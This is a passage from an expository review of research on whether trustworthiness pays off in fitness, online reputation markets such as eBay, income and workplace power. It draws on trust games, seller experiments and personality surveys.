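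This fits poorly with a simple version of the theory, in which generous people attract more partners, who help them raise more children. The researchers had predicted that direct contacts would matter. They suggest that well-placed mothers may get food, information or help more easily, though they did not measure help. Central Agta mothers were also ill more often, perhaps because they caught infections from more parts of the camp.

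Having a large family could also make a mother more central in the network. The network included everyone aged 12 or over, so an older mother's children could be part of it and link her to the people they spent time with. This might be why the association grew stronger with age among the Agta. Contacts were also measured during a single week, after many of the births they were supposed to explain.

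Most importantly, sitting within three metres of someone is not the same as trusting them. A mother might be central because she is reliable, or because she is entertaining, has many sisters or lives in the middle of the camp. To test whether trustworthiness pays, researchers would need to find out which young adults honour trust and count their surviving children decades later.

### Fertility today and selection in the past

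Even a good study of this kind would measure selection only under present conditions. In rich countries, most people decide how many children to have, and Hoyer and colleagues note that some choose to have fewer because they worry about global warming, so their concern for others reduces their fitness. Almost all children there also survive, whatever their parents' reputation, so surveys cannot detect what mattered most to a sick forager, which was help keeping a family alive.

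Modern foragers live in conditions closer to those of our ancestors, but not identical. The Agta trade meat for rice with neighbouring farmers, and the BaYaka trade forest products for manioc, alcohol and cigarettes. Their marriage customs and death rates may also differ from those of foragers 50,000 years ago.

Selection can act on even a weak relationship. In the Dutch survey, people had 1.47 children on average, so an extra 0.05 is about 3 per cent more. If 30 per cent of the variation in prosociality is genetic, and prosociality causes the extra children, average prosociality would rise by about a hundredth of a standard deviation in each generation. A rise of a full standard deviation would take about 100 generations, or roughly 2,500 years, which is fast in evolutionary terms.

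Some of the variation is probably genetic. Arnocky and colleagues cite a twin study in which identical twins were more alike than fraternal twins in both altruism and preference for altruistic mates. But the calculation also holds only if the advantage stays the same for 2,500 years, through changes in religion, contraception, wealth and family life. If religion explains the Dutch correlation, the advantage could vanish or reverse within a few generations. Eriksson and colleagues doubt that people are evolving to be less selfish, because they expect norms and institutions to affect behaviour more than any genetic change.

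## Reputation in markets between strangers

Online markets are a good place to test whether a reputation for honesty brings any gain, though they cannot show whether trustworthy people have more children. On an auction site such as eBay, buyers usually pay before the seller sends the goods, so the seller is in much the same position as the trustee in a trust game. Buyers can see how earlier customers rated each seller and can easily buy from someone else, and researchers can measure the seller's gains in money. In *The value of reputation on eBay*, Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006) contrast eBay, where everyone can look up the same record, with an ordinary shop, whose owner may have a strong reputation with some people, a weak one with others and none with newcomers.

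### One dealer with eight names

Comparing different sellers' prices can be misleading, because a seller with thousands of good ratings may also write better descriptions, answer questions faster and stock better goods. Resnick and colleagues removed these differences by having one member of the team, the postcard dealer John Swanson, do all the selling. Swanson had a score above 2,000 (positive ratings minus negative ones), with only one negative rating. He opened seven new accounts and put together 200 pairs of similar lots of old postcards. He sold one lot from each pair, chosen at random, under his established name and the other under a new one. He gave every buyer the same service.

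Swanson sold 63 per cent of the lots under his established name and 56 per cent under the new ones. Allowing for unsold lots, the researchers estimated that buyers would pay the established seller 8.1 per cent more, or $1.23 on a typical $15 lot. The margin of error is wide, from about 1 per cent less to 18 per cent more.

Some of the difference may have come from old customers. People who had rated Swanson before the experiment accounted for 24 per cent of the interest in lots under his established name, but 11 per cent under the new ones. These buyers could rely on their own experience with him rather than his public score.

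The researchers then bought lots from three of the new accounts and left one or two complaints about each. In 35 further pairs, the accounts with complaints sold 40 per cent of their lots and the others sold 46 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Lots from the accounts with complaints sold for no less. Resnick and colleagues suspect that most buyers looked only at the overall score beside each listing, which a complaint or two barely changed. They cite Cabral and Hortaçsu, who found that the percentage of negative ratings affected prices only after eBay began to display it in 2003.

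Swanson's new accounts collected at most 17 good ratings each, and these made no measurable difference either. In *The Effect of eBay Seller Reputation on Prices*, Highfill, O'Brien and Gretz studied another seller, a car parts dealer who abruptly changed names, and found that positive ratings did raise prices after the change.

### Results from many markets

Diekmann, Jann and colleagues analysed 14,627 mobile phone auctions and 339,517 DVD auctions in *Reputation Formation and the Evolution of Cooperation in Anonymous Online Markets* (2014). Most buyers and sellers could expect to deal with each other only once. Sellers with better reputations sold more and got higher prices.

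The size of the advantage varies a good deal. Resnick and colleagues review 15 earlier studies. In one, golf-club sellers with more than 675 positive comments earned about $46 more per sale than new sellers, over 10 per cent of the average price. In another, a coin dealer's third negative rating cut prices by 11 per cent. Three found no benefit from positive ratings.

Jiao, Przepiorka and Buskens combined more than a hundred such studies in a meta-analysis. A later analysis of their data, enlarged to 406 estimates from 125 papers, confirmed that better reputations generally went with higher prices and more sales, but the correlations were small. The correlation between reputation and sales was about 0.11 higher in China than in the United States. The correlation between reputation and price was about 0.17 lower for used goods than for new ones, even though buyers have more reason to worry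 about the condition of used goods.

Reputation can have a large effect on honesty even when it brings only a small price advantage. Suppose an item is worth $100, established sellers always deliver it, and a fifth of new sellers never do. Buyers should then pay a new seller no more than $80, so established sellers can charge 25 per cent more. If ratings drive out most of the cheats and only 2 per cent of new sellers fail to deliver, buyers can pay a new seller $98, and established sellers can charge only about 2 per cent more. Established sellers then earn little extra for good conduct, but they would still lose customers if they cheated.

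*A Meta-Analysis of Electronic Word-of-Mouth Elasticity* (You, Vadakkepatt and Joshi) combined 51 studies of online reviews and found that 10 per cent more reviews went with about 2.4 per cent more sales, and reviews that were 10 per cent more favourable went with about 4.2 per cent more. But these figures are poor evidence about trustworthiness, since a reviewer who recommends a camera may know nothing about the honesty of the shop that sells it.

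### When buyers can take a seller's word

Some of the most detailed evidence comes from Pokémon cards, whose value depends on their condition, which buyers cannot check from a photograph. Kido and Ohtsubo (2026), in *Reputation and institutional certification as complementary trust mechanisms*, collected 960,029 fixed-price eBay listings from 2025. In 4 per cent, the seller had paid a grading company to certify the card. In 33 per cent, the seller claimed without certification that the card was in good condition, and in the rest the seller said nothing about its condition.

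Reputation by itself had almost no effect on asking prices, but it made a seller's own claims more valuable. For each extra point on the researchers' reputation scale, selling prices relative to market value were about 8 per cent higher for cards that sellers graded themselves and about 7 per cent lower for certified cards. Kido and Ohtsubo think reputable sellers of certified cards accepted smaller margins to sell more of them.

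Their model explains why buyers might believe a claim that anyone can make for free. Let *V* be the value of a card in good condition, and suppose that a bad one is worth nothing. If a proportion *π* of cards are good, a card with no claim attached sells for *πV*. A seller who falsely claims that a bad card is good gets *V* instead, but loses an amount *L* in later business when the buyer complains. Lying does not pay if

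*V* < *L*/(1 − *π*)

Suppose 30 per cent of cards are good. A seller who would lose $70 in later business by lying has no reason to lie about a card worth less than $100. A newcomer who would lose only $7 can be believed about cards worth up to $10. If certification costs $14, the newcomer should buy it for a good card worth more than $30, while the established seller should rely on his reputation for cards worth up to $120. The listings fit this pattern, since certification was most common among sellers with weak reputations and expensive cards.

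In the model, a free claim can be an honest signal. But the listings come from a single period, so they do not show what happened when a seller's reputation improved. Sellers with good reputations may also describe their cards more accurately for other reasons, such as having more experience.

### Laboratory markets

In 2004, Martin Brown, Armin Falk and Ernst Fehr reported on an experimental market in which buyers paid first and sellers then decided what quality to deliver, knowing that better quality reduced their profit. When buyers could recognise sellers from one round to the next, they went back to those who had served them well and dropped those who had not. Long partnerships formed, sellers delivered high quality, and the two sides shared the gains fairly equally. Quality was much lower when buyers could not recognise sellers.

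In a third version, the experimenters enforced whatever quality the buyer and seller had agreed on. Most buyers then stopped caring whom they dealt with, and long partnerships disappeared. Paying honest sellers generously had been worthwhile only while buyers had no other way to get good quality. Reputation added nothing to the price of a certified card for the same reason.

Steffen Huck, Gabriele Lünser and Jean-Robert Tyran (2012) used trust games to compare the effects of information and competition. When trustees were anonymous, trusters placed little trust in them and had little reason to. When trusters could identify trustees, the gains quadrupled, but only to about a third of what was possible. Giving trusters every trustee's full history made no further difference. When trusters could also choose whom to deal with, even a little information was enough to overcome most of the lack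 of trust. A trustee with a poor record then lost business to a better one, whereas without competition a truster could only refuse to trust.

Records can help even when they contain errors. In an experiment by Du and colleagues, a betrayal had a 20 per cent chance of appearing on the trustee's record as honest conduct. Both trust and trustworthiness were still higher than in a market without records.

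### How ratings mislead

Nearly every seller on eBay has excellent ratings. *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets* (Nosko and Tadelis, 2015) reports that sellers' ratings were 99.3 per cent positive on average, and that the median seller's were 100 per cent positive. A stricter measure, which counts positive ratings as a share of all sales, averaged only 64 per cent. A seller with 64 positive ratings, one negative rating and 35 sales without a rating would score 64 per cent on the stricter measure but more than 98 per cent on the usual one. Some of the customers who left no rating were probably content, but others may have been unhappy.

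One reason buyers stay silent is fear of retaliation. When buyers and sellers can rate each other, a buyer who complains risks a bad rating in return. This risk matters most to buyers who also sell, because eBay combined the ratings that people received in both roles. In the trust game in Keser and Späth's *The Value of Bad Ratings*, players trusted less when they could leave only a positive rating or none than when they could also leave a negative one. Allowing only negative ratings did not reduce trust in this way.

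Sellers can also buy praise. If a dishonest seller with six good ratings and four bad ones adds 30 fake good ones, 90 per cent of the seller's ratings will be positive, the same as for an honest seller with 36 good ratings out of 40. In *Biases in online reputation systems*, a survey of the research, Sterner (2026) explains that remedies can create new problems. Strict checks on who may write a review keep out fakes, but they can also reduce the number of reviews and make the reviewers less typical of customers as a whole. Encouraging more people to write reviews evens out random differences of opinion but can let in more fakes.

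A seller with bad ratings can open a new account. In Swanson's market, a new account earned about $1.23 less per sale than an established one. A seller who took a buyer's $15 and kept the postcards to sell again would therefore gain about as much as he would lose over 12 sales under a new name. If he could cheat several buyers before the complaints appeared, he would gain more for the same penalty. As Resnick and colleagues point out, buyers therefore have to treat all newcomers with some suspicion, which puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage. In Kido and Ohtsubo's model, sellers without a reputation can remain stuck in this position, because buyers do not believe them and they have little to lose by lying. Certification gives honest sellers a way to earn buyers' trust.

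Ratings also depend on people who gain nothing by leaving them. In eBay's early years, about half of buyers left ratings, although they could have saved the time and relied on other people's. Diekmann and colleagues found that traders' behaviour largely fitted a wish to reward or punish the other person's conduct and a wish to benefit that person. If so, part of honest sellers' advantage comes from customers' willingness to leave ratings without personal gain.

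### A good record or a good character

Swanson was equally honest under all eight names, but buyers favoured only the name with a long record. The experiment therefore measured the value of the record, not of his honesty. His honesty could still have earned him more in the long run if only an honest person could have built such a record.

A dishonest person can often build a good reputation. Sterner describes a two-round game in which an opportunistic seller delivers the first time in order to cheat the second time. If an honest sale brings a profit of $5 and a dishonest one $15, a seller who cheats immediately gets $15 and loses the next customer. A seller who delivers once and then cheats gets $20, and one who is honest both times gets $10. *Harvesting Ratings* models a new firm with poor products that charges so little that customers rate it well for value. Later buyers then mistake the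 ratings for evidence of quality.

Over a long career, honest and opportunistic sellers become harder to tell apart. In the same example, a seller who makes 50 honest sales earns $250, and one who cheats only on the last earns $260. Both honour trust 49 times when cheating would have earned them more that day, so by the definition used here even the opportunist is trustworthy most of the time. They differ only on the last sale, when there is no later business to protect. Cabral and Hortaçsu found that eBay sellers received more negative ratings than usual just before they left the market, as we would expect if some had been honest mainly to protect future sales. But sellers whose business was already failing might also have provided worse service.

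The distinction between a trustworthy disposition and a good customer rating matters for evolution because only the disposition can be inherited. If a market rewards everyone who behaves well while ratings count, selection should favour people who can tell when ratings count. Heintz and colleagues' case for a real conscience depends on such people misjudging the risk of being caught and on others detecting their motives when choosing partners. Online ratings provide no evidence of either, since a buyer sees only whether the parcel arrived and what was in it.

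Higher prices also do not show that honest sellers come out ahead. Resnick and colleagues explain that, in theory, the extra money should just cover the cost of building and keeping a good name, including the profits sellers give up by not cheating. They could not check this because they did not know how much sellers could make by cheating or how many times they could cheat before buyers noticed.

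## Income, careers and power in large societies

Most people work for an employer who first judges them on an interview and a few references, rather than on public ratings, and can then watch them for years. If employers and colleagues prefer people they can trust, trustworthy people should find work more easily, earn more and rise further. Researchers have looked for these advantages in large surveys and in studies that follow people through their careers, though very few have measured trustworthiness itself.

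### Prosociality and income in 76 countries

Kosse and Tincani used a 2012 survey of about 80,000 people in 76 countries, which together hold about 90 per cent of the world's population. The survey measured altruism by how willing people said they were to give to good causes and how much of an unexpected €1,000 they would donate. It measured reciprocity by how willing they said they were to return a favour and how expensive a present they would give a stranger who had helped them. It measured trust by whether they said they assumed that other people had only the best intentions.

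People who scored one standard deviation higher on the combined measure of prosociality had household incomes about 8 per cent higher. The difference fell to about 6 per cent after the researchers allowed for cognitive ability, measured by people's ratings of their own maths skills. Those with higher scores were also about 0.9 percentage points less likely to be unemployed, compared with an average unemployment rate of 11.7 per cent.

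Household income includes a partner's earnings, so a selfish person with a well-paid partner would count as successful. The survey did not record personal earnings, but the link was about as strong among people who did not live with a partner.

Differences in prosociality mattered more for income in the lower and middle parts of the range than at the top. Compared with the least prosocial quarter, household incomes were about 9 per cent higher in the second quarter, 17 per cent higher in the third and 21 per cent higher in the top quarter. Incomes in the top quarter were therefore only about 3 per cent higher than in the third. This resembles the pattern in the Colombian villages, where people seemed to gain more by not appearing selfish than by appearing unusually generous.

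The link was positive in most countries but negative in Canada and Pakistan. Its strength did not depend on a country's continent or wealth. With 76 countries and typically about 1,000 people in each, a couple of negative results could arise by chance.

Of the three parts of the score, returning favours predicted income best. People who scored one standard deviation higher on it had incomes just under 8 per cent higher, compared with just under 6 per cent for altruism and less than 2 per cent for trust. Returning favours is also the closest of the three to trustworthiness, since a trustee who sends money back is repaying someone. But giving a present to a helpful stranger involves low stakes, and the survey did not ask what people would do if they could gain a lot by letting someone down.

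### Whether money makes people generous

Prosociality may raise income, but income may also raise prosociality, because rich people can afford to be generous. Kosse and Tincani say their data cannot distinguish between the two. In *Greater income and financial well-being are associated with higher prosocial preferences* (2025), Vanags, Cutler and colleagues, including Kosse, used income to predict prosociality in the same survey.

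People with higher incomes reported more altruism and more willingness to return favours. The standardised effects were about .10 and .11, so income shares only about 1 per cent of its variation with either trait. Income also predicted what people said they had done in the past month, especially giving money. For each standard deviation increase in income, the odds of having donated money were 1.56 times as high, compared with 1.27 for helping a stranger and 1.16 for volunteering. This is what we would expect if richer people give more partly because they have more to give. A windfall of €1,000 also means less to a rich person, who can more easily imagine giving half of it away.

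Money cannot be the whole explanation, because giving a stranger directions costs nothing. Still, Vanags and colleagues cite some evidence that cash payments to poorer households increased trust and gift-giving, so income probably has some effect on prosociality.

In the full analysis, by contrast, people with higher incomes trusted others slightly less. When the researchers ignored differences between countries, richer people seemed more trusting. The link within countries was negative in 43 and positive in 33, a split that could easily be due to chance. The small income advantage that Kosse and Tincani found for trusting people therefore depends on the method of analysis.

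### Agreeable people earn slightly less

Personality research seems to point the other way. Agreeableness, one of the five broad traits psychologists often use to describe personality, covers warmth, kindness and consideration for others. Timothy Judge, Beth Livingston and Charlice Hurst reported in *Do Nice Guys—and Gals—Really Finish Last?* (2012) that agreeable people had lower incomes, especially if they were men.

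According to UPI (2011), three of the researchers' four sources were American surveys of workers, including the Wisconsin survey that Fieder and Huber also used. Men one standard deviation below the average for agreeableness earned 18 per cent more ($9,772 a year) than men one standard deviation above it. The Wall Street Journal reports a gap of about 5 per cent, or $1,828, for women.

These well-known figures are much larger than the average in later research. *The relationship between the Big Five personality traits and earnings* (Vella, 2024) combined 52 studies and found that people earned about 1.7 per cent less for each additional standard deviation of agreeableness. The two groups of men differed by two standard deviations in agreeableness, so Vella's average would predict an earnings gap of roughly 3.4 per cent instead of 18. After correcting for journals' tendency to favour striking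 results, Vella put the penalty at about 0.8 per cent per standard deviation.

Alderotti, Rapallini and Traverso (2022), in *The Big Five Personality Traits and Earnings*, reached a similar conclusion from 63 articles. Agreeableness and earnings correlated at −.035 on average. This penalty is small but probably real, since about 42 per cent of the estimates were significantly negative and fewer than 5 per cent were significantly positive. The penalty was larger in English-speaking countries, which may partly explain why the American figures were so high.

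In Vella's collection, the pay penalty for agreeableness was no smaller when researchers compared people in the same occupation. The average estimate was −2.8 per cent in analyses that allowed for occupation and −2.0 per cent in those that did not. This is evidence against the proposed explanation that agreeable people earn less because they choose caring jobs, which pay badly.

Another possibility is that employers pass over agreeable people. Judge and his co-authors had students act as personnel managers and consider candidates for a fast track into management. According to ERE's *Being the Nice Guy Will Cost You $10,000*, the candidates differed only in agreeableness, and the students recommended the agreeable ones less often. They may have doubted that an agreeable manager could refuse a request or dismiss anyone.

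A British Psychological Society summary reports that, despite their lower pay, agreeable people in the same research had stronger social networks, were more involved in their communities and were more satisfied with their lives. If fitness depends on getting help in a crisis, income may be the wrong measure of the benefits of being agreeable.

### Why agreeableness is not trustworthiness

The people who scored high in the surveys had described themselves as helpful, friendly, warm, caring and softhearted, none of which means honest. *Do Nice Guys (and Girls) Really Finish Last?* (Saedi, 2012) lists trust, compliance and altruism as examples of what agreeableness covers, and compliance could lower a person's pay without making that person more reliable. Someone who hates arguments may accept the first salary offered, and may also promise the same weekend to three people because he cannot bear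 to refuse them. A blunt accountant who haggles over her own salary and never falsifies a figure would score low on agreeableness, but most people would rather trust her with their money.

Agreeableness and honesty overlap, since people who score very low on agreeableness tend to deceive and manipulate others. But agreeableness also includes giving way to others, so we cannot use it to measure what honesty alone is worth. Conscientiousness, another of the five traits, covers self-discipline and punctuality, which also make a colleague easier to rely on. In Vella's analysis, each standard deviation of conscientiousness was associated with earnings about 1.6 per cent higher. After correction for publication bias, the figure fell to 0.6 per cent and was no longer clearly different from zero. Conscientious people also work hard, so even this small premium is not clearly a reward for keeping promises.

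Honesty-humility, the trait that covers sincerity and fair dealing, would be a better measure. In 2011, Megan Johnson, Wade Rowatt and Leo Petrini found that care workers who scored higher on it got better performance ratings from their supervisors. This is some evidence that employers value honesty, but good ratings don't necessarily bring higher pay, and honesty may matter more in caring for vulnerable people than in most jobs.

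### Power at work

Success can also mean power. Anderson, Sharps and colleagues (2020), in *People with disagreeable personalities (selfish, combative, and manipulative)*, asked whether unpleasant people gain more of it. They had personality scores for students at American universities and business schools, and contacted the same people about 14 years later, when most were in their thirties. In the first study, 457 people reported their influence at work, their ability to reward or punish subordinates, and their rank in the organisation.

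Disagreeable students had not become more powerful. The standardised effect was .05, with a margin of error from −.04 to .14, which rules out a large advantage but not a slight one. Moderately disagreeable people did no better than the rest. The result did not depend on whether the person was a man or a woman, or whether the workplace was harsh or friendly. Outgoing students did gain more power (.25), which shows that the study could detect an effect of personality.

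The second study explains why disagreeableness made so little difference. This time 540 colleagues rated the behaviour and power of 214 people. Four kinds of behaviour went with power:

| Behaviour at work | Correlation with power | Correlation with earlier disagreeableness |
|---|---|---|
| Intimidating others | .21 | .22 |
| Caring about others and helping them | .36 | −.23 |
| Building alliances with influential people | .49 | −.09 (unclear) |
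| Doing the job well | .45 | −.11 (unclear) |

Disagreeable people frightened their colleagues more and helped them less. People who frightened colleagues tended to have more power, but so did people who helped them. Anderson and colleagues estimated the two effects of disagreeableness on power at .11 through fear and −.16 through helping, so they roughly cancelled out. Fear and helping are much the same routes to power as dominance and prestige in the Colombian villages.

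Neither selfish nor kind people were more likely to reach the top, so the result is less comforting than headlines about jerks suggested. Helpful behaviour was associated with power, but agreeable people, who helped their colleagues more, also intimidated them less. Someone both helpful and forceful might do better than either type.

It is also unclear whether helpfulness led to power or power led to helpfulness. The researchers measured personality before the careers began, but colleagues rated helpfulness and power at the same time. A manager can do more favours than a junior clerk, and people may speak well of someone who decides their bonus. Colleagues who thought a person was competent also tended to think that person was caring, so part of the correlation may reflect a generally good opinion of the person. Anderson acknowledged to Medical Xpress (2020) that the findings may not apply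 to elections, though he expected disagreeable politicians to have trouble keeping allies.

### What generous colleagues gain and lose

Helping at work takes time from one's own tasks. Francis Flynn studied this in 2003 among engineers at an American telecommunications company, who did one another many small favours. Engineers who gave more help than they received had higher status among their colleagues but tended to get less of their own work done. Those who frequently exchanged favours had higher status and got more done. An engineer who helps ten people and can ask all ten for help may save as much time as he spends.

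Similarly, Robb Willer reported in 2009 that members of laboratory groups gave more status to those who sacrificed more for the group. High contributors also had more influence and received larger gifts. When Willer gave people signs of respect for their contributions, they later contributed more. Respect may therefore lead generous people to keep giving, but neither study shows that their salaries rose enough to cover what they gave.

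### Manipulative and callous people

Psychologists have focused on three unpleasant traits: narcissism (an inflated sense of one's own importance), Machiavellianism, and psychopathy (callousness combined with impulsive behaviour). If trustworthiness pays at work, people with these traits should do badly, but the results differ by trait.

In 2016, Daniel Spurk, Anita Keller and Andreas Hirschi compared 793 Germans early in their careers. Narcissistic employees had higher salaries. Machiavellian employees were more likely to be in leadership positions and were more satisfied with their careers. Employees who scored high on psychopathy did worse on every measure. A 2019 meta-analysis by Karen Landay, Peter Harms and Marcus Credé found that people with psychopathic tendencies were very slightly more likely to become leaders but slightly less effective as leaders.

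Australian research described by Medical Xpress (2018) also linked narcissism with higher incomes. The researchers suggested that narcissists may bargain harder over pay. But participants reported their own incomes, and narcissists are the most likely to exaggerate theirs.

Narcissism differs from untrustworthiness, since a vain surgeon may be perfectly reliable. Machiavellianism is closer to untrustworthiness, and its link with leadership is evidence against the simple claim that cheats lose. One possible reason for the link is that organisations choose leaders partly on short acquaintance. People who talked for half an hour could predict each other's honesty only a little better than chance, so a skilled manipulator may well pass an interview, and one who changes jobs often may leave before colleagues share their experiences.

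### Trusting too little and too much

A person's income may also depend on how much they trust others. In *The Right Amount of Trust*, Butler, Giuliano and Guiso (2016) argue that people can lose money by trusting too little, because they miss good opportunities, or too much, because they get cheated.

In their model, people invest money with a partner who may be honest or may keep everything. Suppose that an honest partner pays back 20 times the square root of the number of dollars invested, so that $49 becomes $140, and that 70 per cent of partners are honest. Each investor has $100 and invests whatever amount seems best, given how honest they believe people are.

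| Share of partners the investor believes honest | Amount invested | Average profit |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0 |
| 30 per cent | $9 | $33 |
| 70 per cent (correct) | $49 | $49 |
| All | $100 | $40 |

The investor who trusts everyone gets more back from honest partners than anybody else does, but loses $100 to each cheat.

Butler and colleagues looked for this pattern in a survey of 32 mostly European countries, using data on about 102,000 people who had rated their trust in others from 0 to 10. Household income was highest among people who answered 7. People near the bottom of the scale had about 14 per cent less income, a difference about as large as the advantage of a college degree. Those who answered 10 had 7.3 per cent less. In Sweden, where far more people gave very high answers, income peaked at 9 and was nearly 8 per cent lower at 10. Income peaked at a lower trust rating in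 countries where people trusted one another less, as would be expected if strangers there are more often dishonest.

A straight line fitted to a curve that rises and then falls can be almost flat, which may partly explain why trust predicted income so weakly in Kosse and Tincani's survey.

In the same analysis, more trustworthy people had higher household incomes, while altruism made no significant difference. This may be the most relevant result on income for the question of whether trustworthiness pays. Butler and colleagues included both traits, judged from survey answers, to check that answers about trust were not really measuring something else. The distinction between the neighbour who buys drinks for everybody and the one who repays her loans may therefore matter for income as well. But trustworthiness was a side issue in this research, and people were describing themselves. The analysis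 also compared people with the same education and employment status, so it leaves out any help that trustworthiness gives in finding a job.

Trustworthy people may also lose out by overestimating how trustworthy others are. In trust games that Butler and colleagues describe in an earlier version of the paper, trustworthy people tended to believe that others were trustworthy too. If a trustworthy investor in the example assumes that everyone is like her, she makes $40 instead of $49. Her honesty then leaves her better off than someone with a more realistic view only if she gains more than $9 from being a sought-after partner. The survey supports the idea that such optimism is risky. Using a method meant to isolate the effect of trust, the researchers found that more trusting people were more likely to say that a bank, a food shop, a second-hand seller or a repairman had cheated them.

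### Causes, self-reports and lost jobs

Studies that measure a trait and income at the same time cannot show which came first. Butler and colleagues point out that if money simply made people more trusting, income would not fall again among the most trusting. They also replaced each person's answer about trust with that of someone whose beliefs his salary could not affect. For a Spaniard a tenth of the way up the Spanish trust ranking, for example, they used the answer of the person a tenth of the way up the ranking of Spanish immigrants' children in other European countries. Income still rose with trust and then fell. But this method removes less of the problem than it seems to, because the Spaniard's rank is based on his own answer. If a pay rise made him more trusting, he would move up the ranking and get a different replacement.

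Measuring the trait first is simpler, and Anderson's team did this by starting with students. In studies of agreeableness and pay, the effect of the order is unclear. Alderotti and colleagues found a larger penalty when researchers measured personality before earnings, but in Vella's collection the average penalty was smaller in such studies (−1.5 per cent against −2.6). Even when the trait is measured first, a third factor may cause both the trait and later success. For example, children from comfortable homes might grow up more trusting and also get better jobs through their parents.

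Kosse and colleagues randomly assigned some primary-school children to a richer social environment, which made them more prosocial. If these children later earned more than the rest, family background could not explain the difference. However, the programme might have raised their earnings by helping them at school rather than by making them more prosocial.

Self-reports are a separate problem because people have a reason to call themselves honest. Kosse and Tincani's survey partly addresses this by using questions that had predicted behaviour in games for real money. In Anderson's second study, colleagues also reported on each person's power and conduct, and they largely agreed with what people said about their own influence in their department (a correlation of .67). Tax records would provide a similar check on self-reported income. None of the large income surveys here included colleagues'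 views on whether a person could be trusted.

Dishonest people may also look more successful than they are because surveys of people in top jobs leave out those who lost them. Suppose 100 honest and 100 manipulative people become managers. Ten years later, 80 of the honest ones are still managers and earn $100,000 each, while only 50 of the manipulative ones are still managers and earn $120,000 each. Everyone who lost their post now earns $50,000. In a survey of current managers, the manipulative ones would earn 20 per cent more. If we count everyone who started, the honest group averages $90,000 and the manipulative group $85,000.

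Studies can avoid this problem by following everybody from the start, whatever becomes of them. Anderson's studies come fairly close, but only about a third of the people contacted for the first one replied. The researchers also left out people who worked for themselves or in very small organisations, so a bully whose career collapsed and who now works alone would be missing from the results. Anderson and colleagues also leave open whether disagreeable people keep power as long as others do. If their colleagues eventually push them out, a single measurement after 14 years would miss much of the harm their behaviour does to their own careers.
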